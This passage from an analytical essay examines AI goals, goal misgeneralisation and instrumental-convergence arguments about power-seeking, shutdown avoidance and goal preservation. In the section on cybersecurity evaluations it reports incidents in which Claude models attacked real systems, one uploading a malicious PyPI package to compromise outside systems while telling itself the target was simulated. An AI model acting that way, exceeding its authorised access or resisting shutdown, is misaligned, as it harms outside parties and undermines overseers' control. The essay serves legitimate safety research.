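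Barandiaran and Rama also give conditions for behaviour to be genuinely purposeful. It must begin in relation to a goal and adjust to disturbances and obstacles. When it ends, success must lead to something else, and failure must have consequences, such as another attempt, a different method, or giving up in favour of another goal. They apply these conditions to a well-known mistake babies make. An experimenter hides a toy in place A several times, and a baby between 8 and 12 months old finds it each time. The experimenter then hides it in place B while the baby watches. After a few seconds' delay, the baby still reaches for A.

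Like the CoinRun agent, the baby went where the reward used to be, but what babies do next suggests that they wanted the toy. After searching in the wrong place, they look at the adults around them more often, and experimental psychologists report that some then try place B. By contrast, Barandiaran and Rama point out that a robot may halt at the end of a task simply because its instructions end there. An observer may call this success or failure, but the distinction makes no difference to the robot.

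An agent can plan well with nothing at stake. The agent that moves a company's customer records to a new database meets nearly all of the behavioural conditions, but it has no metabolism, and nobody has shown that it has a web of habits to preserve.

Barandiaran and Rama reply that such a system may be goal-directed but isn't purposeful, because its goals come from a designer or user. Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, help to assess this reply by asking separately whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour as it acts and whether its criteria for success come from the system itself. They answer no to both for language models, which they say can't evaluate their outputs without an external signal. But an agent that runs tests on its own code and fixes what fails is evaluating its work in at least a modest sense, even though the criteria still come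 from outside. Many human standards also come from outside. A nurse learns from others how to dress a wound, but an enactivist can say that the nurse has a life in which doing it badly matters.

Heylighen also replies that the agent's effectiveness depends on what it has learned from people. Any real situation offers far too many possible actions to examine. In chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are 30⁶⁰ possible sequences, more than there are particles in the universe. Organisms cope because their needs make most possibilities irrelevant. Language models have no needs, but they have learned from human text what people find relevant.

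This may be a good explanation of how such an agent works, but a borrowed sense of relevance can be enough for the agent to carry out a harmful plan. Enactivism therefore gives a reason to doubt premise 2, that whatever acts with intentions has standards of its own, but much less reason to doubt the weaker claim that the agent has preferences that motivate it. The coffee robot has no life to preserve either, and it still has a reason to stay switched on.

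Heylighen predicts that a language model is very unlikely to choose harmful steps, because it picks each step as a plausible continuation and most published text condemns murder, theft and fraud. Heylighen assigns zero probability to a model suggesting that paperclips be made out of human flesh. No ordinary text recommends this, so the example is easy, but it is harder to say what a model would do when a harmful step looks like a normal part of the job.

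### One action, three explanations

To check such a prediction, researchers have to infer preferences from behaviour. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* mentioned a result that limits what they can infer. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe an agent as a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation, and a planner p, which turns the reward function into a policy π:

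π = p(R)

An observer can see the policy but has to guess the other two. Suppose a robot always fetches coffee when it could have stayed where it was.

| Explanation | Reward for fetching | Reward for staying | How it chooses | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational, with reward R | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest reward | Fetches |
| Anti-rational, with reward −R | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward | Fetches |
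| Fixed habit | 0 | 0 | Ignores rewards | Fetches |

A robot that fetches coffee could be anti-rational, meaning that it hates fetching coffee but always chooses the worst action for getting what it wants. This explanation is absurd, but it fits everything the robot does. Watching the robot in more kitchens wouldn't rule it out, because the reversed preferences and reversed planning cancel out in every environment. Armstrong and Mindermann prove a more general result: for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. If nothing is known about how an agent plans, its behaviour therefore can't rule out any reward function.

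Scientists usually deal with this kind of problem by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. Changing a rational agent into an anti-rational one takes only a couple of minus signs, so the two descriptions are almost equally long. The fixed habit is even harder to exclude, because any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the policy, and the habit contains hardly anything else. A realistic account of a person also has to specify which of their actions were mistakes, so it will probably be longer. Someone could invent a programming language in which the correct explanation is very short, but no one has a reason to choose that language without already knowing the answer.

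An assistant that guesses a person's reward function wrongly could harm them. If it doesn't know the reward function, then whatever it does, there is some possible reward function under which the person loses at least half as much as they possibly could. For example, if the most the person could lose is 10 units of reward, the assistant can't rule out a loss of 5.

People can understand one another because they share assumptions about what humans want and where they tend to go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and argue that nobody can derive them from observations of behaviour alone. With an AI system, researchers have evidence beyond the record of what it did. They know that reinforcement learning makes rewarded actions more common, so training is very unlikely to produce a perfectly anti-rational planner. They can also examine the network itself. A complete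 list of responses to every possible situation would be far too big to fit in its weights, so a network that does well in very many situations must calculate at least some of its responses.

### What the coin experiment showed

Langosco, Koch and colleagues reported the CoinRun experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022). After the researchers moved the coin, the agents still jumped over obstacles and avoided monsters, but they generally ran to the end of the level without collecting it. They kept their abilities in the new levels but did not pursue the goal their developers intended, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. It differs from a failure caused by a badly chosen reward, because here the reward was exactly what the developers intended. Putting the coin somewhere else in as few as 2 per cent of the training levels made the problem much less common.

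The experiment used small networks in a simple game, so it shows that goal misgeneralisation can happen but gives little evidence of how often it happens in current systems. In a related experiment, agents that had learned to find a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They usually went for the gem, which looked like a preference for colour over shape. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained more than 1,000 agents in a simpler version and tested them on over 10 million episodes. They found that the agents had learned to detect the goal through one particular colour channel, and that the choice of channel was arbitrary. Repeating the same training with a different random seed could change what an agent preferred, because the training environment did not determine the preference.

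*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek et al., 2025) studies a possible remedy. Suppose the coin is at the end in 99.9 per cent of levels and elsewhere in the rest, and an agent that always runs to the end loses 1 point in each unusual level. Its average loss is only 0.001, so ordinary training does little to correct it. A method that looks for the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible score will concentrate on the unusual ones, where the loss is 1. In the experiments, such methods were more robust than ordinary training, though they did not always find the best policy. They also need a training environment that can produce the unusual levels.

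Even a complete record of an agent's behaviour in one environment may not be enough to predict what it will do in another. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) prove this in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* for agents that act on an internal model of the world. They derive bounds on what such an agent might do in a new environment. These bounds may rule out some actions, but often leave more than one possible.

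For example, imagine two CoinRun agents that care only about points. One believes that coins produce points, and the other believes that reaching the end does. They behave identically in training and differently once the coin is no longer at the end, although their preferences are the same. So when an agent does the wrong thing in a new environment, it may have the wrong goal, or the right goal and a false belief. Watching it for longer in the old environment won't distinguish these possibilities. Rafiee and Sutton describe a similar limitation in a system that has learned the sequence of traffic lights. It can predict that red follows yellow, but it has no basis for a prediction when the light breaks down. To learn what an agent would do when its usual pattern breaks, researchers have to test it in an environment where the pattern doesn't hold.

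### Told it was a simulation

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems. It had to decide whether the models had acted on a false belief or pursued the wrong goal. Each model was taking a cybersecurity test in which it had to find a secret piece of text, the "flag", on a fictional target. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had given it access.

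In July, Anthropic described three of the incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). At the time, it thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of the simulation. In September, Anthropic wrote that it had been wrong to state this so firmly when its only evidence was the models' own statements.

In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 read that a user at the fictional company regularly tried to install a package that didn't yet exist on PyPI, the public site from which most Python software comes. It decided to upload a malicious package under that name. To register, it tried many email providers and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number. After it registered and uploaded the package, 15 outside systems installed it. One of them leaked a password, which the model used to enter a security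 company's live database.

Its written reasoning usually described all this as a simulation. Early on, the model wrote that PyPI's protection against bots "smells like the REAL internet". In the next step it reasoned that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be a software supply chain attack and not okay, but then concluded that the internet was probably simulated. Heylighen's prediction was therefore partly right. The model had learned the ordinary condemnation of such attacks and applied it, but its description of the environment made that condemnation seem irrelevant.

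To find out what the models' actions depended on, Anthropic edited the transcripts and ran the models again from various points.

| Model | Change to the transcript | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Signs that the internet was real | Went beyond the test environment about as often as before |
| Mythos 5 | A plain statement that the host was live on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route |
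| Mythos 5 | A reminder to stay within the task | Stopped 90% of the time, or 40% if the reminder came three turns earlier |
| Internal research model | An inserted thought that the system was real | Stopped every time |
| Internal research model | An inserted thought that it was simulated | Never stopped |
| Opus 4.7 | A record showing that the target was a real business | Engaged with it in 67% of runs, compared with 69% before |
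| Opus 4.7 | A notice on the system that access was not permitted | Engaged with it in 23% of runs, nearly always only to read |

False belief explains most in the case of Opus 4.7, but the belief was about permission, not simulation. The model had found a real company with almost the same name as the fictional one, and its reasoning described the users as real. When Anthropic asked, it usually said that it had permission, though it had hardly considered the question. When asked who had given it permission, it always conceded that nobody had. Since a notice forbidding access made such a difference, the model seems to have had some preference against unauthorised attacks, but not one strong enough to make it check whether it had permission.

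The internal research model spent a long time testing whether the internet was real, concluded that it was a sealed copy, and attacked other systems near its target. Near the end it recognised a real company and stopped. The inserted thoughts suggest that its belief about whether the systems were real mattered a great deal. But when Anthropic replayed the moment it had stopped, the model stopped within ten steps only 5.5 per cent of the time. In another experiment, the model saw only clear evidence that the systems were real. It left them alone, then always began looking for other targets that might be simulated. It was trying to finish the task while avoiding systems it knew to be real. When the instructions let it end the task without penalty, it did so every time, soon after losing its original target. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in the fourth incident had also tried to give up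 eight times, but another mistake in the setup prevented it.

Mythos 5 is the hardest case to explain by false belief. When separate copies of the model saw each piece of evidence from the incident in isolation, they judged 79 per cent of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly described only 1 per cent of it that way. Adding signs of reality at one point raised the share of runs in which the model said the internet might be real from about 11 to 88 per cent, but had no clear effect on what it did.

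A simple calculation shows what this implies about its preferences. Suppose an agent gives the flag a value of 1 and harm to a stranger's system a value of −H, and believes with probability q that the system is real. It will go ahead if

1 > q × H

When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 during the run how likely its target was to be real, it answered 5 per cent, then lowered this to 1 or 2 per cent when questioned further. An agent that considered the harm 100 times as bad as missing the flag would have abandoned the plan at either 5 or 2 per cent. Mythos 5 mostly stopped when it had certain proof that the target was real, so it evidently gave the harm some weight, but too little, even if its answer was sincere and it was weighing the outcomes in this way. Anthropic calls this combination recklessness.

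The answer may not have been sincere, and the model's belief and preference may not have been separate. The model acknowledged possible harm most often around the time it committed to the plan, and much less often later, even though the evidence against a simulation had grown. Anthropic concludes that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue. If so, the false belief was partly a result of what the model was pursuing, and it makes little sense to ask how much each was to blame. The effect of the reminder also faded, and after three turns of its own activity the model was much more likely to carry on as before. This suggests something closer to Armstrong and Mindermann's fixed habit.

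These experiments are limited because the edited transcripts still contained the model's earlier harmful actions, which may have made further ones more likely, and because other language models graded most of the results. Tools for reading the models' internal activity gave only weak signs that Mythos 5 doubted its own claims. Anthropic found no sign that any of the models had a goal beyond the task, so the incidents are evidence of models pursuing a given goal too far, not of hidden goals from training. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also describes a separate case, reported by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after testers had deliberately given it access. This kind of behaviour can therefore occur without a mistaken connection.

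Anthropic also built a simulated version of the test to compare newer models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of runs, and Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did in about 30 per cent. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. This time they were right, so their behaviour doesn't show whether they would have acted the same way on a real system.

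## From preferences to control over the environment

When Claude Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, the money was only a means to finishing its test. Under Premise 3, almost any agent that prefers one state of the world to another would likewise find money, computing power or more time useful, so its preferences give it a reason to control more of its surroundings. "Reason" here means only something that would motivate the agent, whether or not the agent endorses its goal.

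### Drives and useful means

Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems are likely to have "basic drives", such as to survive, improve themselves and acquire resources. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts it. Bostrom accepts the underlying idea but thinks the word is misleading, because it suggests an urge. Most people have an instrumental reason to fill out their tax return, for example, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it.

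Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that some things would raise an agent's chances of reaching its goal for a wide range of goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists five: survival, keeping one's final goals, greater intelligence, better technology, and resources.

He allows many exceptions. A program that can copy itself may have no preference about whether a particular copy survives. Intelligence also has disadvantages. The larva of the sea squirt, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

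Resources are the most worrying item on the list. Even an agent with a modest goal might keep acquiring them. Bostrom imagines one that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use more resources to check the count again and again. Each check adds less than the one before, but the agent will keep checking as long as nothing else has a higher expected utility. This assumes that the agent can get the extra resources without giving up anything it cares about. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence without rivals might have to give up very little, because it could launch a single probe that builds copies of itself and spreads through space.

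### Useful, pursued, and pursued to disaster

Thorstad argues that this reasoning runs together claims that need separate support. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes three:

1. Some things would help an agent reach its goals, for a wide range of goals and situations.
2. A wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
3. They would be likely to pursue them to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

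An agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it would help achieve the agent's goals. Thorstad says he could use more money but would not rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Gallow makes the same point in *Instrumental Divergence* about becoming a billionaire, which would be useful but isn't worth the time it would take. Disabling the off switch always makes the coffee robot more likely to get the coffee, but the robot leaves the switch alone if tampering carries a large enough penalty.

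Some people reply that a superintelligence could get money or technology so easily that the drawbacks would hardly matter. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about the agent's desires. Gallow's answer is only partly convincing. Time matters for most goals, and a theft that takes a millisecond uses very little of it. But whether harm to the victim is also a drawback does depend on what the agent wants.

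The third claim is much stronger than the second, since most people pursue some money and almost nobody tries to rule the world. It may also be stronger than the argument about risk requires. Carlsmith needs to show only that some misaligned systems would seek power on a large scale, not that a wide range of intelligent agents would. A defender who relies on this weaker claim has to explain why those particular systems would seek that much power.

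### A junction with three exits

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, try to replace these informal arguments with mathematics. They describe an environment as a set of states with moves between them, and a goal as a reward for each state. They then ask which first move is best for most of the possible goals.

Suppose an agent can go left or right. Left leads to end state A, where it stays forever. Right leads to a junction, where it can choose end state B, C or D and stay there forever. The agent tries to maximize its average reward over an unlimited future, so rewards along the way make no difference. If the four end states' rewards are independent draws from the same continuous distribution, each state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so the best one is beyond the junction in three quarters of draws.

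The theorem counts rearrangements of rewards, so it doesn't depend on a random draw. Any four different rewards, say 1, 2, 3 and 4, can be assigned to the end states in 24 ways. The 4 is beyond the junction in 18 of these and at A in the other 6. "Most" in the theorem means that, for any reward function, at least as many of its rearrangements favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one.

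Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V* is the most reward the agent could collect starting from state s, with rewards discounted by a factor of γ for each step into the future. R(s) is the reward for s, which the formula subtracts because the agent is already there and can't affect it. E is the average over possible reward functions, and the fraction at the front keeps the result on the same scale as a single reward. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the power at A is 1/2, the average of one draw, and the power at the junction is 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

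Now let A stand for being switched off. An agent that is off stays off, while a running agent can usually reach many other states. In the video game Pac-Man, for example, a player about to meet a ghost can reach only a single "game over" state by moving into it, but thousands of lasting outcomes by moving away. Staying alive is therefore best for most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's normal score. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents that maximise average reward would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could.

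### Changing the assumptions

The figure of three quarters is easy to change. The table's percentages for trained agents are invented, and the other percentages follow from the example.

| Assumption | How often going right is best |
|---|---|
| Four independent rewards | 75% |
| B, C and D always have the same reward | 50% |
| B, C and D have the same reward half the time | 62.5% |
| Only the first move matters to the agent | 50% |
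| 90% of agents learn to prefer A, and the rest have random rewards | 7.5% |
| 90% of agents learn to prefer B, and the rest have random rewards | 97.5% |

If B, C and D always have the same reward, the agent gains nothing from being able to choose among them and is in effect comparing two end states. But if all four rewards are equally correlated with one another, each state is still equally likely to have the highest reward, so the probability that the best state lies beyond the junction stays at 75 per cent. That probability falls only when the rewards beyond the junction are more closely correlated with one another than with A's reward.

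An agent might also care about what it does rather than where it ends up. If its only preference is a random one between going left and going right, each is best half the time. If it instead has a separate random preference for each of the four complete courses of action, one direction is again best 75 per cent of the time. Someone who refuses to steal has a preference about the act itself, which having more options after the theft will not outweigh.

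Training can move the figure almost anywhere. An agent successfully trained to accept being switched off will go left, however many states there are on the right. But useful tasks are nearly always on the right. An agent trained to want coffee on the desk needs to stay on until the coffee is there, and we can infer this from its particular goal without counting states.

Turner and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They write that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, and that assuming an arbitrary one is the wrong starting point when we know they are doing so. They add that it may be hard to find a reward function that doesn't reward bad forms of power-seeking. Their theorems also cover only agents that always act optimally, in environments with a finite number of states that the agent can fully observe.

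Turner and Tadepalli later removed the requirement that the agent act optimally. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) applies to any agent that someone could direct towards different outcomes by changing a setting. In the example, even an agent that always picked the worst end state would go right three quarters of the time, because the worst end state is as likely as the best to be beyond the junction. Removing the requirement makes the result more general, but also shows how little it depends on the agent's intelligence.

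Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applies the theory to systems that learn, predicting that they will tend to seek power for most settings of the reward function "insofar as learned policies optimize the reward function they were trained on". The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin did not meet this condition, so the theorem makes no prediction about agents like it. They may still be unsafe, since a goal they learned by accident may also require power.

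### Dreamland

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) tests the counting argument by adding states. Suppose engineers replace the single off state with "Dreamland", a large set of harmless states. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave it. If Dreamland has ten possible end states and the junction on the right still has three, going right is best in only 3 draws out of 13, or 23 per cent. The reasoning that was supposed to show that most agents avoid shutdown would now imply that most agents enter Dreamland.

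If that were true, the danger would be easy to remove. A defender of the theorem would probably say that a sophisticated agent would see that the ten states are much the same and value them alike. Thorstad has some sympathy with this answer, but accepting it means abandoning the counting argument. If the agent values all ten states equally, they count as one state, and we then need to know whether the agent also sees B, C and D as different from one another.

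A defender can reply that an agent controlling a factory can produce many things that differ in ways that could matter for almost any goal, while the states in Dreamland differ only in the number of sheep. This seems right, but it is a claim about which differences matter to agents, and we can't establish it by counting states.

Thorstad also objects to inferring what an agent is likely to do from what is true of most rearrangements of its values. In his example, he can help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values these at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Only 6 of the 24 ways to rearrange these values make helping her best, but that does not make him 75 per cent likely to commit a crime, because his values are not a random rearrangement of the right ones. The values of an intelligent system that has learned about morality, even imperfectly, may not be a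 random rearrangement either.

How good this comparison is depends on training. Upbringing rarely produces people who think murder is mildly good, whereas small agents trained identically except for the random seed have pursued different features of a goal. Although those agents were far simpler than a language model, their differences show that some accidents of training resemble a random draw.

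The theorems also don't show that seeking power harms people. An agent has power in Turner and colleagues' sense if it is well placed to reach its goals, whatever they are. Someone who wants to save the whales seeks power in this sense, and an agent rewarded only for being off has the most power in the off state. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents that care enough about the future will tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of others, but write that they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking disempowers other agents.

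### Stripping a region for its resources

An earlier, 2015 model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares deals with resources more directly. In Thorstad's account of the model, the universe consists of separate regions, and the agent's total utility is the sum of its utilities for each. The agent can move resources between regions. A "cheap lunch" is a way of acting in a region that returns all the resources invested there and sometimes yields more.

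Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove three things about such an agent:

- If it is indifferent to a region, adding a cheap lunch there to an optimal plan leaves the plan optimal.
- If the extra resources would bring it more utility elsewhere, every optimal plan takes resources from the region in some way.
- If it does care about the region, but no change there could matter to it by more than an amount c, every optimal plan still takes resources from it when the gain elsewhere is greater than c.

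In their illustration, each region contains bits that are unspent, spent or disordered. The agent gets one unit of energy by turning an unspent bit into a disordered one, and can use that unit to restore a spent bit in another region. It values unspent bits more in some regions than in others. Suppose it values an unspent bit at 2 where humans live and at 3 somewhere else. Each transfer then loses 2 in value and gains 3, so the agent will keep destroying unspent bits in the human region as long as there are spent bits to restore in the other.

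Thorstad finds this plausible but not new. An agent that cares nothing for humanity will not treat it well, just as Thorstad cares little for coffee beans and grinds them every morning. But designers choose how much weight the agent gives each region, and if they give the human region a weight of 4, the agent will move resources into it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares reply that human preferences are complicated, and that an agent that pushes its surroundings to an extreme is unlikely to satisfy them. A region full of unspent bits might be a terrible place to live. Thorstad answers that this may be true, but the theorems don't show it.

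He also suggests limiting how much utility the agent can gain. Suppose the agent gives human control of the future a value of 1,000 and each factory a value of 1. It will leave people in charge when it can build only 500 factories, but not when it can build a million. Its goal is the same in both cases, but its greater abilities make it dangerous. If factories beyond the first 500 add no utility, no number of them will be worth more to it than human control. This works in the model, where engineers write the utility function, but nobody yet knows how to train a neural network to have such a limit and be sure that it does.

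### An agent with random desires

Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligence's desires would be drawn at random. Gallow's imaginary agent, Sia, assigns a value to every way the world could turn out. These values are drawn independently from distributions that have the same mean and are symmetric around it. Sia's own choices are part of how the world turns out, so she may simply prefer not to do something.

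Gallow proves that if Sia has two options, she is as likely to prefer one as the other, even if one is seizing a data centre and the other is doing nothing. This result is consistent with the junction example, because the agent there can choose where to go next. If a die roll determined the choice among B, C and D, Sia would go right only half the time.

Gallow finds three biases when Sia has more options or later choices. One is that she is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. Suppose two acts have certain results and a third leads to one of two worlds with equal probability. If her values follow a bell curve, she will choose each certain act about 35 per cent of the time and the gamble about 30 per cent. The gamble's expected utility is an average of two values, so it is less likely to be extreme and therefore less likely to be the highest of the three.

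She is also more likely to choose what gives her more choices later, as at the junction. But this is not a bias towards staying alive. Gallow imagines that she can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. If the game has at most ten rounds, she has eleven plans, because she can plan to stop before any one of the rounds or to play them all. Only one plan takes the safe option at the start, so if she is equally likely to adopt any of them, she has a ten in eleven chance of playing at least once.

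Sia's third bias is towards keeping her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between prizes a and b, or adopt new ones that will make her choose a. If she keeps them, she gets the better of two possible worlds, and if she changes them, she gets a third possible world. Keeping her desires is best two thirds of the time.

Gallow concludes that these biases support Bostrom's fears only weakly. A world without people might be more predictable, but the attempt to get rid of them might not be, and other agents may give Sia more choices than she would have alone. A bias towards an act also doesn't make that act likely. People asked for a number between one and a billion may be more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but are still very unlikely to pick it.

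The weak point is the randomness of the desires. In an online discussion of a draft of *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow says that the place to object is the way probabilities are spread over desires, and asks critics which distribution they would use instead. Sia's values have no pattern. If she prefers ten paperclips to nine, we can't infer whether she prefers eleven to ten. The goals that people worry about have patterns, as do the goals that people actually have. An agent that always prefers more paperclips has a use for steel that most of Gallow's agents lack. The result is a good objection to anyone who relies on a completely random goal, but a less effective one to someone who has a particular kind of goal in mind.

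### Keeping a goal until tomorrow

Gallow calls the preservation of desires the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, by Southan, Ward and Semler, rejects the usual argument for it. An agent is instrumentally irrational if it has a goal and fails to take the means to it. But an agent that abandons its goal no longer has it, so it can't fail in this way afterwards. Southan and colleagues claim only that instrumental rationality doesn't forbid abandoning a goal. They don't claim that agents will abandon their goals, or deny that keeping a goal usually makes success more likely.

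One critic replies with the example of Marian, who needs two days to paint a wall blue. Unless she presses a "goal-preserve" button before the first evening, her goal will disappear overnight and the wall will stay unfinished. According to Southan and colleagues, she is never irrational if she doesn't press it, because she paints on the first day and no longer wants a blue wall on the second. The critic thinks she is irrational when she decides not to press the button, because she still has the goal then and pressing the button is necessary to achieve it.

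The disagreement is partly about how an agent evaluates the future. Suppose an agent can make 10 paperclips a day for two days. After the first day, it can switch to counting specks of dust, and it could count 1,000 of them on the second day.

| | Score by its present goal | Score by whatever goal it has each day |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps its goal | 20 | 20 |
| Switches to dust | 10 | 1,010 |

An agent that uses the first method will keep its goal. One that uses the second will switch to the easiest goal it can find, as another participant in the online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* points out. Southan replies that the paper assumes neither method. An agent could foresee that it will stop making paperclips and regard this as irrelevant, because by then it won't want any.

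Marian's critic seems right about an agent that wants the wall to be blue, since abandoning the goal prevents that. The paper is more convincing about an agent that wants to paint only while it has the goal, as a person may want to finish a game only while it interests them. Southan agrees in the discussion that AI systems might protect their goals for other reasons, such as being built to care about things as humans do. The paper therefore removes an argument that was supposed to cover every rational agent, but leaves open how trained systems will behave.

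### Comparing one means with another

Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is about what would help an agent reach its goal. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, argues that the thesis therefore needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. Many philosophers think that an agent has a reason to do whatever promotes its goals. On probabilistic accounts, roughly, an act promotes a goal by making the goal more likely to be achieved. On other accounts, promotion depends on how well the act fits the goal. Sharadin argues that neither kind of account supports the dangerous form of instrumental convergence.

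The coffee robot shows why the choice of account might matter. Disabling the switch raises its chance of success from 90 to 100 per cent, compared with doing nothing. But if asking its colleagues not to touch the switch would also raise the chance to 100 per cent, disabling it is no improvement on asking. Whether disabling the switch promotes the goal therefore depends on which alternative it is compared with. An agent that maximises expected utility doesn't need to settle this, because it compares all its options. It would be indifferent between disabling the switch and asking, and a small advantage to either would determine which it chose.

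Ranking options by how much power they give is also difficult. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses decision theory and concludes that there is at least some truth in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals. But the claim may not help much with predictions, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by power. For instance, an agent might have to choose between a large sum of money and access to a laboratory. Which gives it more power depends on whether it wants to buy land or cure a disease. The ranking is clear when one option includes everything the other offers, such as both the money and the laboratory rather than the money alone. Predictions from instrumental convergence should be more reliable in such cases, provided the larger option has no drawbacks of its own.

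### How far a trained agent would go

If counting possible goals isn't enough, the case for the third claim must rest on the goals that training produces. In the 2026 paper, Thorstad considers the argument that developers will deploy misaligned systems and that these systems would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. This argument doesn't work as it stands, because a system can be misaligned but harmless, for example if it cares slightly too much about people drinking green tea. The argument works only if the systems give human disempowerment far too little weight, or value something else so much that a feasible amount of it would outweigh all the harm.

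People who expect AI systems to pursue badly stated goals at all costs point to cases in which an AI earned its reward without doing what its designers wanted. One agent, tasked with minimising the number of dry tomato plants it could see, put a bucket over its head. Russell imagines a more serious case, in which a machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours to test drugs on them. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this if it were a superintelligence with that goal. It said it would not, because the aim was to save lives and reduce suffering. He takes this as evidence that language models are much less likely than simple agents to pursue a badly stated goal at all costs.

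A system's answer to a question is weak evidence of what it would do, as the phone number incident shows. Mythos 5 had reasoned that uploading its package to the real site would be wrong, but this did not prevent the harm.

The same incident supports Thorstad's second claim on a small scale. Mythos 5 looked for cryptocurrency once its plan required some, so nobody had to give it a desire for money. Ward and colleagues' test could confirm that the money was only a means. If it was, the offer of a free phone number should have ended the search for cryptocurrency.

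But none of the models in Anthropic's four incidents is known to have gathered resources for general use, and two of them apparently treated stopping as acceptable once the task seemed impossible or off limits. The models sought what their next step required, which is much less than the third claim needs. An agent whose task lasted for years and always went better with more computing power would have more steps that required it to gather resources or keep running.
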